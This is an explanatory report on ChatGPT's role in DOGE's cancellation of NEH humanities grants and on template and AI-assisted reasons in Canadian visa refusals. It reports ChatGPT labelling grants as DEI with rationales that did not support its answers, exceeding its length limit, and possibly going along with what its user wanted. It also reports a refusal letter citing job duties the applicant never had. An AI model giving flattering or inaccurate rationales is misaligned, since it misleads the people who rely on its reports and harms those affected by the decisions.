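The grants came from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that has funded scholars, museums, archives and documentary makers since 1965. The officials, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House unit that President Trump created in January 2025. Scholarly associations and grant holders sued. In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, Judge McMahon (2026) reconstructed the process from emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony.

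### From staff ratings to a cancellation list

On his first day in office, Trump ordered agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) or environmental justice, as far as the law allowed. A second order targeted "gender ideology". NEH staff rated each grant awarded since January 2021, when President Biden took office, as high, medium, low or "N/A" for its connection with these subjects.

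Fox had begun his own keyword search before he met the agency's leaders on March 12, 2025. His search terms included "tribal", "immigrants", "melting pot" and "gay", and he sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". According to the American Council of Learned Societies' *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), the search terms didn't include "white" or "heterosexual".

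The next day, the agency sent Fox and Cavanaugh its staff's ratings. For each grant that staff had rated N/A, Fox gave ChatGPT the short description from the agency's records. His prompt began "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He asked for a factual answer of less than 120 characters, starting with "Yes." or "No." followed by a brief explanation. Fox didn't define DEI, and he testified that he didn't know how ChatGPT understood it. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

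Fox then combined ChatGPT's answers with the staff's ratings in a spreadsheet that had a "Yes / No DEI?" column and a "DEI Rationale" column. If staff had flagged a grant, the rationale was only that the NEH had identified DEI involvement. For the others, Fox pasted in ChatGPT's explanation.

Finally, Fox and Cavanaugh turned to the roughly 400 Biden-era grants that neither the staff nor ChatGPT had linked to DEI. The American Council of Learned Societies cites Cavanaugh's testimony that he and Fox presumed these grants were wasteful unless they fit the new administration's priorities.

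| Stage | Grants |
|---|---|
| Descriptions that Fox gave ChatGPT | 1,162 |
| Marked as DEI, by staff or by ChatGPT | 1,057 |
| On DOGE's lists to cancel | About 1,477 |
| Biden-era grants spared | About 40 |

The 1,057 include grants that staff had flagged and Fox never gave to ChatGPT, so they are not a subset of the 1,162. McMahon doesn't report how often ChatGPT answered "Yes", but the number can be estimated roughly. The last two rows add up to about 1,517 grants, of which about 460 had no DEI mark. If ChatGPT had answered "No" for all of those, it answered "Yes" for about 700 of the 1,162, or 60%, though the agency's own staff had seen no connection with DEI in any of them.

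### Two grants and their rationales

One grant paid for a documentary about the Colfax Massacre of 1873, in which a white mob killed dozens of Black people in Louisiana. ChatGPT answered "Yes" because the film "explores a historical event that significantly impacted Black civil rights". When a lawyer asked why that would be DEI, Fox replied under oath, "It's focused on a singular race." Michael McDonald, then the NEH's acting chairman, testified that he didn't think the grant involved DEI.

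This rationale seems to reflect Fox's criterion fairly accurately. He counted a focus on a minority group as DEI, and ChatGPT's sentence described that focus. This accuracy later made the sentence useful to the plaintiffs, because the Constitution restricts decisions based on race.

Another grant supported *How the City Became Plastic*, a history of how the plastics industry got American cities to rewrite their building and waste codes. ChatGPT again answered "Yes", explaining that the industry had influenced city officials, "impacting waste management and infrastructure codes", and added "#DEI". The explanation summarizes the project fairly but doesn't identify any connection with diversity, equity or inclusion.

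Many other rationales had the same problem. ChatGPT flagged a project to digitise old Boston Pops concerts because it would share "valuable cultural heritage". It flagged a whaling museum that had promised visitors an "inclusive" experience, apparently because of that one word.

McDonald noticed that some of the rationales made no sense. On April 1 he recommended that Fox spare every grant whose rationale made clear that the grant had no DEI component. Fox and Cavanaugh refused. A "Yes" therefore counted against a grant regardless of the explanation that followed.

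### The reasons in the letters

Grant holders received neither the label nor the rationale. Fox sent them near-identical letters from an email account outside the agency's usual system, with McDonald's name typed at the bottom. The letters gave several grounds for cancelling:

- The grant no longer served the agency's "needs and priorities".
- The grant "materially fails to comply" with its own terms.
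- The agency was redirecting its money to further the president's agenda.
- An executive order required the agency to stop every activity that the law didn't demand.

Nobody had checked whether any grant holder had broken the terms. The American Council of Learned Societies points out that the executive order cited in the letters doesn't mention the NEH. The president's agenda did play a part, but citing it explains about as little as a bank citing "credit policy" when it refuses a loan. The director of the Colfax film couldn't have learned from it that the film's subject was the problem.

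| | Grants marked as DEI (1,057) | Other cancelled grants (about 420) |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons in the letter | Priorities, non-compliance, the president's agenda, an executive order | The same |
| Reason in the spreadsheet | A staff flag or ChatGPT's explanation | No DEI rationale |
| What the evidence indicates | A perceived link to DEI, and an award under Biden | An award under Biden, unless the project suited the new administration |

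In a May 2025 post about the cancelled grants, DOGE promised that future awards would go to "non-DEI, pro-America causes". This public account matched the spreadsheet more closely than the letters did, but it didn't explain why DOGE had also cancelled about 420 grants that weren't marked as DEI.

Even inside the agency, Fox gave a false reason for hurrying. He told McDonald that he and Cavanaugh were "getting pressure from the top", but Cavanaugh later testified that the White House had not pressured them and that the claim was a tactic to speed things up.

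### How much the DEI mark mattered

McMahon found that DOGE cancelled the 1,057 marked grants because of their perceived link to DEI "and that basis alone". That fairly describes how Fox and Cavanaugh selected them, since Cavanaugh testified that a grant related to DEI couldn't go on the list to keep. But about 420 of the roughly 460 unmarked grants also lost their funding, so removing the mark would have raised a typical grant's chance of survival only from zero to about 9%.

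Even that figure is probably too high for the history of plastics project, because the grants that survived were mostly for archival projects such as the papers of George Washington and Thomas Jefferson. The project would probably have lost its grant even if ChatGPT had answered "No", just as the bank applicant with two disqualifying problems would still be rejected if only one were fixed.

The evidence that the award date mattered is strong. On the day they met, Cavanaugh sent McDonald a spreadsheet called "Biden Grants". It listed 1,295 awards with about $322 million still unpaid, which he thought the government could "presumably" claw back. McDonald testified that the aim was to "start afresh" with as clean a slate as possible. The review would have excluded an identical grant from 2020, so the award date was itself a criterion.

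However, there can't have been many older grants to compare. The American Council of Learned Societies says that DOGE cancelled 97% of the agency's active grants. With so few left, the numbers alone aren't enough to distinguish hostility to Biden's grants from a wish to cancel nearly every grant that still had money attached, so the evidence has to come from the emails and testimony.

It's harder to explain why DOGE kept the grants it did. McDonald couldn't say why it had kept a project on the records of Jewish federations, or one that added entries on the Revolutionary era to an encyclopedia of Virginia.

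### How the criteria came to light

In July 2025 the plaintiffs had little evidence about how DOGE had chosen the grants. McMahon ruled that month that they would probably win their free-speech claim, but hadn't yet shown the same for their claim that DOGE had exceeded its authority.

The government then gave the court 27 documents as its record of the decision. None identified the selection criteria or mentioned ChatGPT. In December, McMahon held that this record was incomplete and allowed discovery, in which a party can demand documents and question witnesses under oath. The government produced about 3,700 more documents, and the prompt and ChatGPT's answers came out for the first time. With this evidence, the plaintiffs won on both claims.

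Reading the rationales closely would have revealed much less than the lawsuit did. McDonald had read some and could tell that they were poor, but he didn't know that ChatGPT had written them. Nothing in them showed that Fox had used ChatGPT only on grants that staff had cleared, or that a "No" rarely saved a grant. To learn this, the plaintiffs had to obtain the prompt, several versions of the spreadsheet and the final lists, and question the people who had made them.

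Discovery is slow and expensive, and it depends on what records people keep. Fox, Cavanaugh and McDonald had all used Signal, a messaging app that can delete messages automatically. The plaintiffs asked for sanctions over lost messages, but McMahon refused because the plaintiffs had won without the messages and hadn't shown that anyone meant to destroy evidence.

The reasons given in testimony are also stated reasons, and they come long after the decision. Fox explained why the Colfax film counted as DEI only when a lawyer showed him ChatGPT's rationale, and he might not have thought about it in March 2025. Emails and spreadsheets from the time are better evidence of how the decision was made.

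It is hard to settle whether Fox used the keyword list to choose grants. He said that he had discarded it and hadn't used it. The plaintiffs replied that he had emailed it to himself on April 3, but that proves only that he still had it then. McMahon treated the keywords as one of the selection criteria, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence about ChatGPT's answers, which Fox copied word for word into the lists.

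### The ruling and the government's case

On May 7, 2026, McMahon ruled the cancellations unlawful. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by penalising grants for viewpoints associated with DEI and for their association with the Biden administration, and the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection by using race, religion, sex and other protected traits to choose which grants to cancel. She also found that Congress had never given DOGE power over NEH grants. She ordered the government to withdraw the letters and barred it from cancelling the grants again on similar grounds, but she didn't order it to pay the money.

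The government described the cancellations as a lawful effort to carry out the president's orders and reduce spending. It didn't dispute that officials had chosen which grants to cancel based on their perceived relation to DEI. It argued that it has no duty to subsidise every kind of speech and that McDonald had made the final decision. It denied classifying grants by protected traits, and said the cancellations served legitimate goals such as "prioritizing merit" and "reducing wasteful spending".

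McMahon accepted that a new administration may set new priorities for future grants within the law. But Congress had told the NEH to support work on minority and tribal cultures, and DOGE had treated those subjects as grounds for cancelling grants. She found no evidence that anyone had compared the projects' merits. She also rejected the claim about McDonald, who had written to Fox that "it's your decision".

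The government also argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any classification by viewpoint. It said Fox had used ChatGPT only to identify how a grant might relate to DEI, and Fox called the answers an "intermediary step". McMahon replied that "ChatGPT was the Government's chosen instrument". DOGE had picked the tool, written the prompt and set the criterion, then adopted the answers as its own. She found no sign of "any meaningful review" of whether the rationales made sense, and the government couldn't name one grant that Fox had kept because he disagreed with a "Yes" from ChatGPT.

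On this reasoning, officials who adopt a machine's rationale are as responsible for it as if they had written it. That is a sensible rule for lenders and employers too, but the ruling doesn't bind them because it concerns constitutional limits on the government. Even if Fox had reviewed the rationales carefully, discarded every absurd one and kept only those like the one for the Colfax film, the cancellations would still have rested on an unconstitutional criterion.

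MTSU's *Judge rules Trump administration’s cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional* reported that it wasn't immediately clear whether the government would appeal.

### How much of this was ChatGPT's fault

Fox's prompt would have produced many weak reasons from almost any system. It asked whether a grant related "at all" to DEI without defining the term, a test that nearly every humanities project meets. It also required the verdict first, so ChatGPT had to explain an answer it had already given. Fox used ChatGPT only on grants that staff had cleared, so its mistakes could add grants to the DEI list but not remove any.

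The length limit is a weaker excuse for ChatGPT's answers. Its answer about the plastics project runs to 178 characters, over the 120-character limit, and still doesn't mention anything related to DEI. "No. This is a history of how the plastics industry changed city building codes" would have fit. The American Council of Learned Societies quotes a longer version of the prompt that included an instruction not to use the phrase "this description", but the plastics answer used it. Fox was responsible for the question and for relying on the answers, but ChatGPT also followed its instructions badly.

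McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had inferred what DOGE wanted and supplied rationales to please it. This is possible, since language models often go along with their users, but ChatGPT also seems to have answered "No" several hundred times. If Fox sent each description in a separate conversation, ChatGPT couldn't have detected a pattern in his requests, and McMahon's opinion doesn't establish whether he did.

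She also inferred from the wording of hundreds of rationales that ChatGPT had answered "Yes" solely because a project involved a particular race, sex or other protected trait. That inference assumes that the rationales reflected the actual reasons for ChatGPT's answers, which experiments on other models give good reason to doubt. Her conclusion about the government is better supported, because Fox testified that he agreed with some of these classifications and gave race as the reason.

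McMahon's best evidence about ChatGPT itself is a pair of projects for veterans. ChatGPT answered "Yes" for a discussion series on Chinese American veterans and "No" for a programme in which veterans and other West Texans would read war literature. She concluded that ethnicity explained the different answers. It probably did, but the descriptions also differed in other ways. The first project aimed to recognise the veterans' service, and ChatGPT mentioned that aim in its explanation.

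A cleaner test would be to delete "Chinese American" from the first description and run the prompt several times with each version, much as Karvonen and Marks changed the names on résumés. Another would be to add a definition of DEI to the prompt and remove "at all". Researchers could still run both tests because the descriptions and the prompt are in the court's exhibits, but OpenAI has replaced ChatGPT's models since March 2025, and the newer ones might give different results.

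## Template and AI-assisted reasons in Canadian visa refusals

When a Canadian officer refuses a visa, the applicant can ask the Federal Court for judicial review. The judge checks whether the decision was lawful and reasonable, but doesn't make a new decision on the application. The judge usually works from the application and the officer's written reasons, without internal drafts like those that exposed ChatGPT's part in the US humanities grant cancellations. Officers prepare many of their written reasons in Chinook, a spreadsheet tool that offers ready-made reasons.

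### Ready-made reasons in a spreadsheet

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), the department that handles visas, introduced the Chinook tool in March 2018 for temporary visas such as study and work permits. According to IRCC's *Processing aids*, the tool is based on Microsoft Excel and shows an applicant's details in a single window, so officers don't have to switch between the slow screens of the main case system. The officer prepares the decision in Chinook, with reasons if it is a refusal, and then imports this into the main system.

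According to the Federal Court's decision in *Mehrara v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2024), Module 3 of the tool sorts information into columns, such as age and marital status. Module 4 gives officers pre-generated reasons for refusal, which they can adapt to the applicant.

IRCC maintains that Chinook contains no AI and neither makes nor recommends decisions. Chinook does display notes from other automated tools, such as a note that the applicant is a minor or has other applications open.

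Most immigration lawyers first heard of Chinook in 2021, according to *Lack of clarity on how immigration officials use automated tools leads lawyers* (Mach, 2026). An IRCC official disclosed the tool in a sworn statement after Abigail Ocran challenged the refusal of her study permit, arguing that the reasons read as contradictory and even inhuman. Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed, a lawyer who has represented several hundred applicants, says people submit very complete applications and get generic refusals unrelated to their evidence. She blames both the technology and pressure on officers to work quickly. Karina Juma, another lawyer, argues that a tool can in effect make a recommendation by how it sorts and presents information.

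IRCC reports that Chinook has raised the number of applications processed by up to 35%, depending on the office. With the same staff and hours, a 35% increase would mean officers spend about 26% less time on each application. If they used to spend all of the saved time waiting for screens to load, they may read as carefully as before. The figure is equally consistent with the applicants' suspicion that officers read less.

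### What a judge looks for

In *Vavilov* (2019), the Supreme Court of Canada held that a reasonable decision must be justified, transparent and intelligible. A reader must be able to follow how the officer got from the facts and the law to the result. Visa officers can keep their reasons short because they handle so many applications, but they must respond to the applicant's main points.

Several rules favour the government. The applicant has to show that the decision was unreasonable. The judge presumes that the officer considered all the evidence unless the applicant shows otherwise, and normally won't weigh the evidence again.

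In *Haghshenas v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023), the Federal Court upheld the refusal of a work permit to Majid Haghshenas, an Iranian citizen who wanted to start a business installing elevators and escalators. The only reason in his refusal letter was that the officer wasn't satisfied he would leave Canada at the end of his stay, based on the purpose of his visit. But the officer's notes listed much more specific problems with his business plan, which forecast profits of over $540,000 in the first year without evidence of any clients and budgeted for an office but not for a warehouse to hold the equipment.

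Haghshenas argued that AI had produced the decision through Chinook. Justice Brown found that an officer had made the decision, and that its reasonableness didn't depend on whether AI was used. Anyone with the business plan could check most of the officer's concerns against it. It's less obvious why a poor business plan would make someone overstay, but the judge's task wasn't to decide whether he would have reached the same conclusion.

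Haghshenas also complained that he hadn't received the notes with his letter. The judge held that applicants who want the notes must ask for them. The letter alone can mislead. In El Sadek, decided in January 2025, the letter gave three reasons for refusing a work permit, but the Federal Court found that the officer's notes showed only one.

### When the template doesn't fit

Farshid Safarian, a 32-year-old industrial engineer from Iran, applied to study for an MBA. In *Safarian v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023), Justice Grammond of the Federal Court observed that the officer's notes were largely boilerplate that judges see repeatedly and that appeared to come from Chinook. He didn't object to the boilerplate in itself, but he had to be satisfied that the officer had considered the facts of the case.

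The officer's main concerns were that Safarian's earlier studies were in another field, that he had held the same job for seven years, and that his employer's letter promised a promotion without mentioning a raise. Grammond called these reasons "devoid of logic". People often take an MBA after working in another field, and a promotion is a benefit even if the letter doesn't mention pay. Grammond sent the application to a different officer.

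Grammond also ruled that one judge's acceptance of a sentence doesn't protect it in later cases, and that a sentence rejected in one case may be reasonable in another. IRCC therefore can't collect sentences that judges have accepted and rely on them for every applicant.

He applied the same approach soon afterwards to Ms. Khosravi, who wanted to study in order to build and run a resort hotel on family land in northern Iran. The Federal Court found that the officer had answered her study plan with three boilerplate sentences common in similar decisions.

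Fatemah Mehrara's case shows in more detail how a judge compares an officer's reasons with the applicant's file. She had trained as a chemical engineer and run a production business in Iran until the COVID-19 pandemic halted it. She wanted a master's degree in management so she could set up and run a production workshop, and her study plan listed the skills she lacked. The officer still saw no "logical progression" in her studies and career, and found it unclear why a self-employed person would want to study.

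Justice Battista held that the officer had to explain why this conclusion was preferable to Mehrara's detailed evidence. The officer had also written that Mehrara's ties to Iran would weaken because her son was coming with her, although her husband was staying behind. Battista cited an earlier ruling that this reasoning would mean refusing everyone who travels with a family member. Judges can't rerun an officer's decision with one fact changed, but Battista did something similar by asking what the stated reason would imply for other applicants.

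The notes on Mehrara and Haghshenas close with the same formula, that the officer isn't satisfied the applicant will leave Canada. They even share a misplaced full stop after "Weighing the factors in this application". The government won one case and lost the other because of the more specific reasons before the formula.

### The material that IRCC deletes

Mehrara's lawyers also wanted Chinook's spreadsheets and the officer's working notes, which are temporary reminders written while reviewing a file. IRCC deletes all of this daily. IRCC's *CIMM* (2024), a briefing for a parliamentary committee, presents the lack of storage as a privacy measure that avoids creating another database of personal information.

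Battista accepted that working notes are evidence of an officer's thinking, but held that such thoughts are "only marginally relevant, if relevant at all" to judging the reasons. The mismatch between the reasons and Mehrara's evidence was enough to decide her case, and he did not find a sufficient connection between Chinook and the officer's error.

He still warned that routine deletion "may not reflect best practice". The missing material could matter more in files with risk indicators, which alert officers to trends that IRCC has detected, but Mehrara's file had none.

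The deletion makes it very hard to prove that Chinook affected a decision. In *Raja*, another case the government won in 2023, the applicant lost on this point because he had no evidence that the tool had caused the officer to overlook something important (Karas and Asadi, 2026, *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*). Applicants must show how the technology affected the result but often can't get the information to do so (Karas, 2026, *AI and accountability*). They do better when they challenge the stated reasons.

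### Reasons that arrive too late

At Safarian's hearing, the government's lawyer argued that the promotion might change nothing, because the duties of Safarian's current job matched, almost word for word, those in his employer's letter. This was a better argument than the officer had given, but Grammond refused to consider it because the officer's notes didn't mention it and nobody knew whether the officer had made the comparison. The letter was also ambiguous about which job it described.

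The Federal Court applied the same rule in *Bista* in 2026 (Carolino, 2026, *Federal Court remits case, as reasons of immigration minister's counsel can't replace*). A woman from Nepal had applied to take a two-year digital marketing course in Montreal. The officer listed the factors to consider, then simply declared that she hadn't shown how the course would advance her career or that she would leave Canada after it. The government's lawyer tried to explain what the officer might have inferred from the file. Justice Roy answered that "it is not for counsel to find dots and connect them". A judge may connect them, but only if the officer's notes already make the connection easy to see.

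This rule protects applicants from reasons that someone invents once the case is in court, but not from reasons written before the refusal goes out. If an officer decides to refuse and then adapts a paragraph from Module 4 before signing, a judge will treat that paragraph as the officer's own reason.

### Job duties that the applicant never claimed

In February 2026, IRCC refused permanent residence to Kémy Adé, a health scientist from France with a doctorate in the immunology of ageing. She was working as a postdoctoral researcher at McMaster University. The refusal letter said her duties didn't match the Canadian work experience she was claiming, according to *When AI gets it wrong* (Powell, 2026), which draws on the Toronto Star's reporting. The letter described an electrical job in which she wired control circuits, built panels for robots, wrote programs and fixed faults. Adé had never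 done or claimed to have done any of this work.

The letter disclosed that IRCC had used generative AI to process the application, apparently a first for an immigration refusal. It said an officer had verified all the generated content and the AI had not made or recommended the decision, according to the Star report quoted in Slashdot's *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties*. Adé's lawyer said he would "love to see what the officer saw". After the Star asked about the case, the department said that a human officer had made the decision and that generative AI was not involved in it. IRCC reopened the file when her lawyer requested reconsideration.

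The department's position on generative AI was already confusing. IRCC's *Question Period Note* (2026), dated that same month, states that IRCC doesn't allow generative AI tools to support decisions on applications, but also that it uses generative AI to create summaries. IRCC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, also published in February, commits staff to rigorously validating AI-generated information against reliable sources.

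Two accounts fit what the public knows about Adé's letter. An AI tool may have produced a false summary of her work that the officer relied on. In that case, the letter gave the officer's actual reason for refusing her, but the reason was untrue, and the AI influenced the decision without recommending one. Alternatively, the officer may have refused her for another reason, and the tool may have made up the one in the letter. The department's account would then be accurate, but the letter would misstate why the officer refused her.

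The duties may also have come from another applicant's file. Only the records of what the tool and the officer saw could show what happened. In all three scenarios, verification failed, because comparing the letter with Adé's application would have revealed the error.

A judge wouldn't need to know which account was right, since the duties in the letter weren't in the file. The Federal Court dealt with another invented statement in *Horvath*, decided on November 3, 2026. *Adjudicator relied on 'phantom' citation to remove refugee status* (Mach, 2026) reports that a refugee tribunal had taken away a man's refugee status after quoting a Federal Court ruling that doesn't exist. Justice Grant sent the case back despite finding it "completely unclear" how the quotation had arisen. The man's lawyer doesn't believe AI was involved and suspects carelessness.

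### Judicial review as an audit

Suppose an officer decides to refuse a young, single applicant after glancing at her age, marital status and nationality. The officer then chooses a template about weak study plans and accurately fills in her course, her employer and the fact that she already has a similar diploma. The officer would have refused her with a different template even if her plan had been excellent, so the plan wasn't a decision criterion.

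A judge would probably uphold this refusal because the stated reason is logical and responds to the file, the judge presumes that the officer read everything, and the working notes no longer exist. The table shows the probable outcome of review in four situations.

| How the officer decided | Written reason | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Weighed the file | Logical and answers the main evidence | Upheld |
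| Weighed the file | Ignores the main evidence | Set aside |
| Didn't weigh the file | Logical and answers the main evidence | Upheld |
| Didn't weigh the file | Ignores the main evidence | Set aside |

The result in every row depends on the written reason. Judicial review therefore tests whether a refusal is defensible on its stated grounds. This helps applicants like Safarian and Mehrara, but it is a weak test of whether those grounds actually led to the decision. Better templates, or a language model that adds accurate details from the file to every refusal, could help more refusals pass review without officers giving them any more thought.

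Judges also see only the refusals that people challenge. Applicants need money, must act quickly and have to get the court's permission before a full hearing, so many will find it easier to reapply or give up. *Unreasonable Immigration Refusals on the Rise in Canada* (Creates and Trecroce, 2025) analysed court decisions and found that judges often set refusals aside because officers had failed to engage with key evidence or give coherent reasons. That doesn't tell us how common such failures are among all refusals, since people who were given obviously bad reasons have the best cause to sue. A convincing but unfaithful reason is more likely to persuade an applicant or her lawyer that a challenge would be hopeless. Applicants also have no reason to challenge approvals, so their lawsuits won't show whether officers approve similar files.

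Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence* recommends access-to-information requests and changes to the law over judicial review as ways to learn how the government uses these tools. IRCC could also audit a random sample of refusals against the files, including those that nobody challenged. It could test whether study plans affect decisions by giving officers copies of old applications with only the plan changed. If officers refused applications with strong and weak plans equally often but chose different paragraphs to explain why, the paragraphs would not be the reasons for the refusals.
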